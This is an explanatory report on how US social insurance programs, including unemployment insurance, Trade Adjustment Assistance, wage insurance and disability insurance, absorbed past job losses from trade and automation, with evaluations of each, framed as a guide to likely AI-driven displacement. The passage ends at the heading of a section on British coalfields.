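# How social insurance absorbed past job losses from trade and automation, and what that predicts for AI

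## The programs a displaced worker can turn to, and who pays for them

Social insurance is the group of public programs that pay people when a defined event, such as job loss, disability or old age, cuts their income. Governments built most of these programs in the twentieth century to deal with individual misfortune and recessions. Since the 1960s, the programs have also supported people who lost their jobs when imports, mine closures or machines ended whole lines of work in particular places. Economists call people who lose established jobs this way, through no fault of their own, displaced workers. In the United States, most of the public money that reached them came through general programs such as disability insurance, health coverage and pensions, and little came through the programs Congress designed for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now displace workers faster than trade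 and earlier automation did, in more occupations and higher up the pay scale. Those earlier job losses provide the main evidence about which programs would bear the cost.

Displacement is common even in ordinary years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or eliminated the position. This section uses an invented example to show what such a worker can claim. He is a single man of 52, with no children at home, who earned $50,000 a year until his employer closed the plant.

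### Unemployment insurance

He can claim unemployment insurance (UI) at once. States run it under broad federal rules, and a claimant must have enough recent earnings, have lost the job through no fault of his own, and be able to work and looking for work. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) notes that most state formulas replace half of the claimant's average weekly wage up to a ceiling. Half of his wage is $481 a week. Massachusetts, where the ceiling is $1,051, would pay all of it. Mississippi caps benefits at $235, so his replacement rate, the share of lost income that a benefit replaces, would be about 24 percent there.

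Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, so he can normally collect at most about $12,500. Until 2022, a worker who had lost his job to imports could also apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered longer benefits, training and, from age 50, wage insurance. Wage insurance applies when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and it covers part of the difference between the old wage and the new one.

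UI lengthens automatically only through a program called Extended Benefits. Every state must pay up to 13 more weeks when UI claimants reach 5 percent of the insured workforce over a 13-week period and that rate is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. States may adopt other triggers, including one that allows 20 extra weeks when total unemployment reaches 8 percent and is rising. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, the extra weeks cannot exceed half of a state's regular maximum unless the state has adopted the 20-week trigger. A state that pays 12 weeks would therefore usually add only six.

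These triggers suit a national recession. A plant closure can put much of a town out of work but barely change the state's unemployment rate, and a region where unemployment stays high for years eventually fails the test that compares its current rate with its rate in recent years. Extended Benefits have not been payable in any state since April 2022. Any further weeks of benefits depend on Congress, which has passed temporary extensions nine times since 1958, each in response to a recession.

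Employers pay for nearly all of unemployment insurance. A federal tax of 0.6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $42 a year, covers administration, loans to states and half the cost of Extended Benefits. State payroll taxes fund the regular benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) estimates that these state taxes raised about $43.7 billion in fiscal 2025, while benefits cost $37.7 billion.

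Federal law also requires states to set each employer's tax rate by the benefits its former workers have drawn, a practice known as experience rating. A firm that lays off many people therefore pays more later, up to a maximum rate that the state chooses. Federal law requires that maximum to be at least 5.4 percent, on at least the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. In a state that uses both minimums, the highest tax is $378 per worker per year, and the 52-year-old's $12,500 in benefits would equal 33 years of the tax on one worker. If his employer has gone out of business, it pays nothing more, and other firms in the state make up the difference.

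Each state keeps its tax receipts in a UI trust fund account, which should grow in good years and shrink in bad ones. If the account runs out, the state must still pay benefits, and the federal government lends it the money. If the loan stays unpaid for roughly two years, the federal payroll tax on that state's employers rises until the debt is repaid. At the end of fiscal 2019, only the US Virgin Islands had such a loan. A year later, after the pandemic layoffs, 19 jurisdictions owed a total of $34.1 billion. The tax increase may come while the local economy is still recovering.

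### Health coverage

The layoff usually ends his health insurance too. A federal law, COBRA, lets a worker stay in the employer's plan for up to 18 months after losing a job, if the employer had at least 20 employees. He pays up to 102 percent of the plan's full cost, including the share his employer used to contribute, according to the Department of Labor's *A Worker's Guide to Health Benefits Under COBRA*. He also loses this right if the employer stops offering any health plan, as happens when a whole company closes.

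His other option is the Marketplace, the government-run exchange for private insurance, where he has 60 days after losing coverage to enroll. The federal government pays part of the premium through a tax credit. For 2027, the credit stops at an income of $63,840 for a single person, according to *Jeffries Promises a Fast ACA Subsidy Vote* (Phillips, 2026), which gives the figure for a buyer nearing Medicare age. Half a year's wages plus 26 weeks of UI would give the 52-year-old an income of $37,500, well below the limit. He cannot get Marketplace savings while enrolled in COBRA, according to *Losing Job-based Coverage*, a leaflet from CMS, the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency.

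Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, takes applications all year and has no time limit. The federal government pays at least half of its cost, and 90 percent for adults who qualify through the 2010 expansion; states pay the rest. In states that adopted the expansion, a single adult qualifies with a monthly income below about $1,840. UI of $481 a week is $2,083 a month, so this man would qualify only after his unemployment benefits ran out. In states without the expansion, an adult with no children at home usually cannot get Medicaid. The Marketplace credit generally starts at the poverty line, so a man with no income in those states may get neither Medicaid nor the credit.

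Medicaid and the tax credit expand without a new law because anyone who meets the rules can enroll. A state's Medicaid bill therefore rises in the same months that its tax revenue falls.

### Food aid, cash aid, disability and early retirement

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, provides food aid. Eligibility depends on income and sometimes savings, not on being unemployed, and the program grows automatically as more households qualify. The federal government has historically paid the whole benefit and split administrative costs with the states. The standard gross income limit for a single person is about $1,730 a month, though many states set it higher, so unemployment insurance (UI) benefits may disqualify a displaced worker from this program too. An adult without dependents who is not working or training for about 20 hours a week can generally receive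 SNAP for only three months in any three-year period.

Cash aid is even scarcer. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main welfare program, serves families with children, so a single worker without children cannot get it. Federally funded aid is limited to five years. The federal government gives each state a fixed annual grant for the program, which does not grow when layoffs rise.

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) covers people who have paid payroll taxes for long enough and have a medical condition that prevents substantial work and will last at least a year or end in death. Workers and employers fund it through the federal payroll tax, and states pay none of the benefits. Payments start after a five-month wait, and Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, starts 24 months after that. Most recipients stay on SSDI until retirement or death,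 according to *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013). A worker who had steadily earned $50,000 would receive about half his former pay. From age 52 to the full retirement age of 67, he could collect more than $350,000, compared with $12,500 from UI.

Job loss alone does not qualify anyone for SSDI, and UI claimants must certify that they are able to work, which is nearly the opposite of what disability applicants must prove. But the two groups overlap, because many people in their fifties have bad backs or weak hearts and keep working as long as a familiar job allows it. Social Security also considers age, education and past work, and its rules ease at 50. A person who is limited to desk work and has no skills that transfer to it can qualify at 52, while a 40-year-old with the same condition would not. SSDI has no trigger tied to unemployment. It grows when more people apply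 and examiners approve them, without a vote in Congress or any cost to the state where the plant closed.

The same payroll tax finances Social Security retirement benefits, which workers can claim from age 62. For people born in 1960 or later, claiming at 62 permanently cuts the monthly payment by 30 percent. A man whose UI ends at 52 and a half must wait more than nine years for the next cash benefit that requires neither a medical finding nor a poverty test.

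### How much a displaced worker loses, and for how long

Whether 26 weeks of benefits is enough depends on how long workers' earnings losses last. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), the classic study, matched the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986 with records of their employers. It followed people with at least six years at one firm who left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm had cut its workforce by more than 30 percent, and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. A simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the losses, because earnings at troubled firms began to slip about three years before the layoff, and displaced workers also missed the raises they would otherwise have had.

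Six years after separation, these workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. Former manufacturing workers who found other manufacturing jobs lost about a fifth of their earnings, while those who had to leave the sector lost 38 percent. The study also included only workers who had some wages in every calendar year, so it left out anyone who stopped working for good, including most people who moved onto disability benefits. The median worker in the study was 37. The journal version, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), found that losses varied only slightly with age.

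Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 and included years with zero earnings in its averages. The main group was men aged 50 or younger who had spent three or more years at a firm with at least 50 employees. In the first year, men displaced in recessions earned 39 percent less than comparable men who stayed, and men displaced in expansions earned 25 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15 to 20 percent for men displaced in recessions and about 10 percent for those displaced in expansions. The total loss over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, was 1.4 years of former earnings for men displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years for those displaced when it was above 8 percent.

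Estimates of the loss are larger when displaced workers are compared only with workers who never leave their firm. Adding people who quit or left in smaller layoffs to the comparison group shrinks the estimate by about a quarter, but the loss still lasts far longer than any UI claim. For men aged 51 to 60, Davis and von Wachter put the loss at 1.8 years of earnings over the following decade, which is $90,000 for the man in the example. A full 26 weeks of UI at half pay would replace 14 percent of that.

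Losses vary widely between workers. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that workers who moved quickly to a new job lost nothing on average, while those who were jobless for a long time had large and lasting losses. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, found that a minority whose earnings collapsed accounted for much of the average loss in West Germany. UI therefore runs out for the workers who lose the most. Recent American figures show the same split. In January 2026, two-thirds of the long-tenured workers displaced since 2023 had jobs again, and about half of those who had gone from one full-time job to another wage or salary job earned at least as much as before.

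### Tracing a national shock through local economies

Earnings records rarely show why a firm shrank, and few large data sets track a worker's wages and public benefits together. Most of the later evidence on who paid for displacement therefore comes from comparing places. The usual unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labor market. Autor and colleagues used the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States.

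The method starts from the industries a place already had. When Chinese furniture imports surge, a zone full of furniture factories takes a harder blow than one full of hospitals. Autor and colleagues assign each zone a share of the national growth in imports in every industry, in proportion to its share of that industry's jobs, and divide by the zone's total employment:

import exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (zone's jobs in the industry ÷ national jobs in the industry) × (growth in US imports from China in the industry ÷ all jobs in the zone)

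Suppose a zone has 10,000 workers and 2 percent of the nation's furniture jobs. If furniture imports grow by $1 billion, the zone's exposure rises by $20 million, or $2,000 per worker. The researchers test whether employment fell more, and benefit payments rose more, in zones with higher exposure.

Imports can also grow for reasons that help local factories. A housing boom, for example, raises both furniture imports and furniture jobs, which would make the damage from import competition look smaller than it was. To avoid this bias, Autor and colleagues used a stand-in for each zone's actual exposure, which economists call an instrument. They predicted exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, and from the zone's industries ten years earlier. If Chinese furniture gained market share in all these countries at once, the likely cause was in China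 rather than in the American housing market. Studies of automation similarly use the spread of industrial robots through European industries. The instrument could still mislead if a change common to all rich countries, such as automation that weakened their labor-intensive industries, drew in the imports. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but a second method based on China's export performance relative to America's gave similar results.

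A deeper limit is that the comparison measures only how much worse one zone did than another. The equation includes a separate constant for each period, which absorbs whatever affected all zones equally, such as cheaper goods for consumers, weaker national demand, or a UI extension that Congress grants to every state. A shock that destroyed the same share of jobs in all 722 zones would therefore not appear in the estimates. To turn the local estimates into a national total, a researcher has to make an assumption about what happened in the least exposed zones that cannot be determined from the data.

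## Trade Adjustment Assistance, from 1962 to its lapse in 2022

For sixty years Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) added retraining and longer income support to unemployment insurance (UI) for people who lost their jobs to imports. It is the longest-running American program for displaced workers and probably the most studied. Critics have argued that it missed most of the people hurt by trade and that it did little for those it reached. The evidence for the first criticism is much stronger.

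### The bargain of 1962 and the cuts of 1981

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who sat on a presidential commission on foreign economic policy. In 1954 he proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade, and the commission voted him down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy introduced a similar plan in the Senate and later made it part of his presidential campaign, which helped him win labor's endorsement. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 made the plan part of a bargain in which unions would accept lower tariffs and the government would help the workers hurt by them.

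The program promised generous benefits. The new allowances and unemployment insurance together could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and workers in training could receive allowances for another 26 weeks, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). But workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. The test was already strict, and the Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, made it stricter by how it interpreted the rules. In more than six years, the Commission received 26 applications and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

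Unions came to call Trade Adjustment Assistance "burial insurance" because it paid workers a little after they lost their jobs and did nothing to save those jobs. In 1973 President Nixon proposed phasing it out and giving all unemployed workers better benefits instead, an idea that has returned in the debate over AI. Congress chose to fix the program with the Trade Act of 1974, which raised the allowances, loosened the requirement to show that trade had caused the job loss, and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. Between 1975 and 1981 the government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980.

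Not all of these people had lost their jobs for good. Workers who qualified in the 1970s were more likely than other displaced workers to return to their old employer. In 1981 Congress, at President Reagan's request, cut the allowance to the level of UI and limited it to workers whose UI had run out. Officials also became much stricter, approving fewer than 15 percent of claims in 1981 and 1982, down from 81 percent in 1980. By 1982 only about 30,000 people were receiving benefits. Need had not fallen in the same way. The Pennsylvania layoffs that Jacobson and colleagues studied took place between 1980 and 1986.

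### Expansion, and the lapse of 2022

Congress attached most later expansions to trade bills. After the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1993, the program covered workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, Democrats demanded a larger program in return for renewing the president's authority to negotiate trade deals. The resulting law added a tax credit for health insurance, a trial of wage insurance for older workers, and coverage for workers at suppliers of affected companies.

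The 2008 recession led to the program's largest expansion since the 1970s. The 2009 stimulus law admitted service workers for the first time, lengthened income support for people in training to a maximum of two and a half years, and made wage insurance a regular part of the program. In fiscal 2010 the government certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980. Congress extended the program again in 2015, but political support for new trade agreements then fell, and the program lost the trade bills through which Congress had renewed it. Congress let it lapse in 2022. Since then it has served only workers approved earlier, and the second Trump administration has proposed closing it.

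TAA was always small, but it spent a lot on each participant. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) report in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that the program spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. In 2021 it had only 21,286 participants.

### From a layoff to a training course

Displaced workers could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance only if someone had filed a petition for the whole group of workers at their plant within a year of the layoff. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that from 1974 to 2016, groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, employers 36 percent, and unions and state career centers 13 percent each.

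The petition went to an investigator at the Department of Labor in Washington. To approve it under the later rules, the investigator had to find that imports had cut the firm's sales, that the firm had moved production abroad, or that it supplied or bought from such a firm. Investigators could subpoena company records but still had to use judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of new machinery, which did not count. Two workers with the same skills and the same loss could receive very different help, depending on whether they had lost their jobs to imports or to machines. Over the life of the program, the department approved about 61 percent of petitions. In Hyman's data, the approval rate was 22 percentage points higher when the employer filed than when a state career center did.

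An approved petition covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from about a year before the filing until two years after the decision. The state then got the workers' names from the employer and wrote to them. Each worker had to visit a local office to establish individual eligibility. Under the 2002 law, a worker had to enroll in training within 8 weeks of the certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever came later. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the extended income support unless the state granted a waiver.

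If the 52-year-old from the previous section had lost his job to imports under the 2002 rules and completed these steps, TAA could have continued his $481 a week for 26 weeks after UI ended, and then for another 52 weeks while he trained full time. He would have received about $50,000 over two years instead of $12,500, and the program would have paid his tuition.

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012) summarized six years of research for the Department of Labor, including visits to more than 100 local offices. It found that about half of eligible workers received any significant benefit. More than 90 percent of those participants drew extended income support, but only about half took training that TAA paid for. So roughly one eligible worker in four retrained at the program's expense. Deadlines for enrolling in training did little to raise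 that share, because states issued so many waivers.

Some eligible workers who took no significant benefit may have found jobs. In the two years after their layoffs, this group worked and earned about as much as similar people outside the program. Others faced long delays, and Equitable Growth reports that even successful applicants often waited months or years after the layoff for their first services. After the glassmaker Owens-Illinois closed its plant in Clarion, Pennsylvania, the government certified the entire workforce for assistance. Six years later, only about 35 people had returned to college, finished a degree or completed vocational school, according to the National Skills Coalition's *How the Losers in America's Trade Policies Got Left Behind*.

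### How many workers it reached

The program existed for events like the rise in imports from China in the 2000s. From 2004 to 2006, it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth compares these figures with an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

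The 2 million figure is a total of jobs lost over several years, some of which may have disappeared through unfilled vacancies, while the TAA figures are annual counts of people. At its 2004–2006 pace, TAA would have covered about 1 million workers over the eight years from 2000 to 2007 and put fewer than 400,000 into training, including people who lost their jobs to imports from countries other than China. Only about half of the eligible workers took up a significant benefit, so the number of people who got real help would have been perhaps a quarter of the number of jobs lost to China alone. Workers in import-hit industries turned to disability insurance far more than to TAA, as a later section describes.

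The program's design explains much of this gap. It excluded service workers until 2009. It never covered the waitress or car dealer who lost work because the factory's employees had stopped spending, although such losses can be a large part of the damage in a small town.

Congress tried to help whole communities, but on a very small scale. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, a program offered loans and grants to counties that had lost jobs because of the agreement. The program took more than three years to write its guidelines and begin paying out, and it received less than $45 million in total. In 2002, the Senate passed a broader TAA for Communities, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Congress enacted a version in 2009 but had repealed it by 2012, arguing that it duplicated the work of the Economic Development Administration, a small agency in the Department of Commerce.

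### Whether it helped the people who enrolled

Evaluations from the 1980s onward mostly found that TAA did little for participants' earnings. The largest covered workers who lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006. For that study, two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, matched each participant with UI claimants from similar areas who had similar jobs, ages, schooling and earnings but no access to TAA, and followed both groups for about four years. The firms could not assign benefits at random because every eligible worker had a right to them.

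The program led people to train. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) reports that 66 percent of participants received some training, compared with 27 percent of a matched comparison group, and that participants spent an average of 49 weeks in training, compared with 6. But in the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked about as many weeks. Younger participants had caught up in employment and earnings, while older ones had not. Among participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, 37 percent were working in the field they had trained for.

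D'Amico and Schochet put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Participants bore about half of that, $26,837, because the extra benefits did not make up for the wages they lost during an average of 80 weeks in the program. The rest of society bore the other $26,965, just over half of which was program spending. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. In a Heritage Foundation report, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Muhlhausen (2013) cited the evaluation as further evidence that the program was ineffective and costly.

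The calculation left out Congress's purpose in 1962, which was to make freer trade politically possible. D'Amico and Schochet estimated that even a modest contribution to passing trade agreements would have made the program worth its cost. There is some evidence that compensation affects politics. In a study of the 2004 election described by Equitable Growth, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses from foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had denied aid to a greater share of workers. These findings support Congress's reasoning, but they do not show that TAA secured any particular trade agreement.

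Hyman used a different method and evaluated the training more favorably. The department assigned petitions to investigators mainly according to their workloads, and some investigators approved a much larger share than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore get different decisions depending on who read their petitions. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions the investigator had approved. An investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. Hyman then used Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers to compare people whose approval had depended on which investigator they were assigned.

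Workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In places with high unemployment, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. The annual earnings advantage shrank to nothing by the tenth year, but only in states where training was short.

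The two studies' results differ partly because their comparison groups differ. In the 2012 evaluation, nearly all participants had drawn the extended income support, which began only after UI ran out, so most had gone about six months without a job. The comparison group included people who had found work within weeks, and matching on age and past wages cannot remove that difference. When the evaluators compared participants only with people who had also used up their UI, the earnings gap in the fourth year disappeared. They treated this as the most favorable estimate, since the prospect of TAA benefits may have kept some participants on UI until it ended. Hyman avoided the problem by comparing everyone at approved plants with everyone at rejected ones, whether or not they enrolled.

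The studies also differ in timing. About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished after the Great Recession had begun, while many of the comparison workers had found jobs before it. Hyman's records covered two decades of layoffs and a longer follow-up. The longer follow-up cannot explain the whole difference in results, because if the gains faded to nothing by year ten, they must have come earlier, and the 2012 evaluation found no gain in year four. The comparison group and the recession probably explain most of the difference.

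The results are also closer than they first appear, because Hyman's $50,000 gain in earnings doesn't subtract the program's costs. Training cost about $10,000 a year and income support about $15,000, so two years of both would cost as much as the ten-year gain. Hyman estimates the program's rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 percent, and regards this as a minimum because many of the approved workers never enrolled. But low enrollment also makes the $50,000 estimate harder to believe. Hyman cites an estimate by Schochet and colleagues that 25 to 45 percent of workers offered TAA took it up. If only people who enrolled benefited, they would have gained an average of $110,000 to $200,000 each over ten years, in a sample limited to workers who had earned less than $50,000 a year. It seems safer to conclude that training helped some workers for several years than to rely on the exact amount.

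### Wage insurance for workers over 50

Older workers did worst in the 2012 evaluation, and they have the fewest years left to benefit from a new skill. Wage insurance offered them another choice. From 2009, a certified worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. The total could not normally exceed $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. If the 52-year-old who had earned $50,000 took a job at $40,000, he would receive $5,000 a year and reach the limit after two years. If the new job paid $30,000, he would receive the full $10,000 in the first year.

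The trial version that began in 2002 attracted few people. Workers had to find a job within 26 weeks and give up TAA's training and extended income support, and many had never heard of the option. The 2009 version relaxed these rules, but just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

Hyman and fellow economists Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit to estimate the offer's effect. A worker who loses a job just after turning 50 should resemble one who loses it just before, except that only the older worker qualifies immediately. But the rules for disability benefits also ease at 50, which could lead some people to stop looking for work. The researchers therefore measured how outcomes changed at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted that change from the one among workers with certified petitions.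 Their data covered 28,000 workers with certified petitions and 48,500 with rejected ones.

On this measure, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. This effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year. By then, eligible workers had earned $18,260 more in total, or 26.6 percent, not counting the program's payments. They returned to work about three months sooner, and the extra time in work accounted for about two-thirds of the earnings gain. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs. The program also did not move more workers into new industries, as its early supporters had hoped it would. The worker in the example was expected to lose about $90,000 over a decade, and an extra $18,260 would make up about a fifth of that.

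Half of the estimated 14-point effect comes from subtracting the change among rejected workers. Two years after the layoff, eligibility at 50 had raised the share of former earnings that certified workers were receiving by 7.0 percentage points, while turning 50 had lowered it by 7.1 points among rejected workers. The estimate for total earnings also depends on both groups, because it combines a growing gain among certified workers with a loss that appeared among rejected workers from the fifth quarter after the layoff. The researchers had a good reason to subtract that loss. Disability rules ease at 50 and again at 55, when nothing changes in wage insurance, and certified workers' earnings fell at 55 by about as much as rejected workers' earnings did at 50. Still, a reader who doubts that the two groups are alike has reason to expect a smaller benefit.

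Wage insurance also appears to have paid for itself. Over four years, the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker in extra taxes and lower UI payments. It likely spent about $2,970 per eligible worker on wage insurance and $149 on administration, counting workers who never claimed. Savings still exceeded costs when the researchers used only the certified workers, without the subtraction.

Similar programs abroad did less well, and their rules may be the reason. A Canadian experiment paid 75 percent of the wage gap but required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did. The American results also come from a small program, which covered fewer than 0.3 percent of new UI claimants. Employers did not know which applicants qualified, so they had no reason to change the wages they offered. If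 most displaced workers had the same coverage, some employers might offer less, and subsidized workers might take jobs that others would have filled. Hyman and colleagues' estimate of the savings includes neither effect.

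## Mine and mill closures, and the growth of disability rolls from the 1970s to the 1990s

Retraining and wage insurance are meant for displaced workers who will take another job. Many of the miners and factory workers who lost their jobs from the 1970s to the 1990s never worked again, and a growing number lived on disability benefits, often until they reached retirement age. Congress had not created Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) for this purpose. Displaced workers also moved onto disability benefits in Britain and the Netherlands, under very different rules. Economists still disagree about how many of these recipients were too ill to work and how many could have worked but had no job.

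### Coal prices and disability payments in Appalachia

Heavy work damages people's health, and poor health makes people lose their jobs, so high numbers of disability recipients in a declining region do not prove that job loss put them on the rolls. *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (Black, Daniel and Sanders, 2002) avoided this problem by studying Appalachian coal country, where earnings rose and fell with the price of coal. Coal boomed in the 1970s, when oil became expensive, and slumped in the 1980s. Energy markets, not changes in miners' health, caused both swings, so the paper could show how disability payments responded to them in places that depended on coal.

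When local earnings fell by 10 percent, SSDI payments rose by 3 to 4 percent. Payments from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which applies the same medical test but serves poor people whether or not they have worked, rose by 4 to 7 percent. The boom raised earnings and reduced the number of people on disability programs. Lasting changes in earnings had a much larger effect than temporary ones, probably because applicants have to stay out of work for months with no certainty of success. A miner who expects the mine to reopen soon has little reason to apply.

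These percentages apply to a small base. Suppose a county's residents earn $1 billion a year and receive $20 million from SSDI. If earnings fell by $100 million, SSDI payments would rise by $600,000 to $800,000 a year, less than 1 percent of the lost earnings, even though SSDI could replace half or more of an individual miner's wage.

### How SSDI became easier to get and worth more

In the late 1970s the growth of the disability rolls alarmed the Social Security Administration, which tightened its medical standards. The share of applicants who won benefits fell from 45 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 1980. Congress then ordered more frequent reviews of people already on the rolls. Over the next three years, during a deep recession, the agency ended benefits for more than 380,000 people, 40 percent of those it reviewed. The public reacted fiercely, and seventeen states refused to carry out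 the reviews.

Congress reversed course in 1984 and required examiners to give more weight to pain, to evidence from the applicant's own doctor, and to how well a person with a mental illness could function at work. Examiners also had to consider whether several minor conditions added up to a disability. The agency could no longer stop someone's benefits without substantial evidence that the person's health had improved. From 1985 through 1989, the agency removed fewer people on medical grounds than it had in the first five months of 1982.

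The economists David Autor and Mark Duggan described this reversal and a second change that nobody had planned. In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), they showed that SSDI had come to replace much more of a low-paid worker's wage. The cause was the benefit formula:

monthly benefit = 90 percent of average past earnings up to a first threshold + 32 percent of earnings between that and a second threshold + 15 percent of earnings above the second threshold

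Social Security adjusts both a worker's past earnings and the thresholds in its benefit formula for growth in the national average wage. His replacement rate therefore stays the same if his pay grows as fast as the average, and rises if his pay lags behind. For example, if the first threshold is $400, a man who earns $1,000 a month would get 90 percent of the first $400 and 32 percent of the other $600. That comes to $552, or 55 percent of his pay. If the national average wage then grows by half while his pay stays at $1,000, the threshold rises to $600, and the adjustment might lift his average past earnings to $1,250. His benefit would then be $748, or 75 percent of his pay.

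In 1979, SSDI cash benefits would have replaced 52 percent of earnings for a man aged 55 to 61 whose pay was at the 10th percentile for his age. By 1999, they would have replaced 74 percent. If Medicare and his job's fringe benefits are included, the rate rose from 67 to 104 percent, so by 1999 he would have been slightly better off on SSDI than at work. For a man at the 90th percentile, the cash rate rose only from 20 to 24 percent.

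Between 1984 and 2001, the share of adults aged 25 to 64 on SSDI rose by more than 60 percent, to 3.7 percent, or 5.3 million people. Mental disorders and musculoskeletal conditions, typically back pain, rose from 30 percent of new awards in 1983 to 46 percent in 1999, while cancers and circulatory diseases fell from 39 to 23 percent. New recipients were younger and less likely to die soon, so they stayed on the rolls longer. Besides rule changes and lost jobs, Autor and Duggan (2006) attributed some of the growth to more women having worked long enough to be insured, but little to the aging of the baby boomers.

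### Why unemployment rose less than job losses implied

Most people who could qualify for SSDI do not quit a job to get it. Autor and Duggan's argument depends on people they call conditional applicants, who would rather keep their present job than go on SSDI but would apply if they lost it. Workers have to give up a wage to apply, but after a layoff they have already lost that wage and their next job will probably pay less. Easier screening and higher benefits therefore increase the number of conditional applicants, but the increase does not appear in official statistics until people lose their jobs.

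To test this, the economists predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries, much as the import studies do for commuting zones. After 1984, SSDI applications became two to three times as responsive to job losses of the same size. Before 1984, when the share of people without a high school diploma who had jobs fell by 1 percentage point, the share outside the labor force rose by 0.46 points and the rest of the fall appeared as unemployment. After 1984, essentially all of it appeared as a rise in the share outside the labor force.

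Falling wages could also have driven these workers out of the labor force, so Autor and Duggan looked for a difference that only SSDI could explain. The federal benefit formula does not adjust for regional pay, so SSDI replaces more of a typical wage in low-wage states. Labor force participation among high school dropouts in those states rose relative to other states during the clampdown, then fell relative to them after 1984. Participation among better-educated workers showed no such pattern. The link remained after they controlled for state differences in wages, death rates, immigration, imprisonment and unemployment insurance (UI), although falling wages also had a separate effect.

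The study's best-known result is an estimate that the national unemployment rate for adults aged 25 to 64 would have been about half a percentage point higher in 1998 without the changes in SSDI. By 1998, the industries that employed high school dropouts in 1984 had shrunk by 8.53 points relative to the rest of the economy. After 1984, each point of lost employment pushed an additional 0.34 points of dropouts out of the labor force, so without the changes in SSDI another 2.9 percent of dropouts would have counted as unemployed. Dropouts made up 12.1 percent of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3 percent of adults that age were in the labor force. Multiplying 2.9 by 0.121 and dividing by 0.803 gives 0.44 points, compared with an actual unemployment rate of 3.4 percent.

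This is a rough number. The 0.34 has a standard error of 0.16, so the data are also consistent with an effect close to zero or nearly twice as large. The calculation attributes the whole change in behavior after 1984 to SSDI, and it cannot separate the effect of looser screening from that of higher benefits. It estimates how official statistics would have classified these people, not whether they would have found work.

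SSDI also missed many of the people who left the labor force. In 1999, about 40 percent of male high school dropouts aged 40 to 54 who were outside the labor force received it, hardly more than in 1984. Autor and Duggan expected the rolls to grow by another 40 percent relative to the population over about a decade, because new recipients were staying on them much longer. The rolls kept growing until the mid-2010s.

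### Incapacity benefits in the British coalfields

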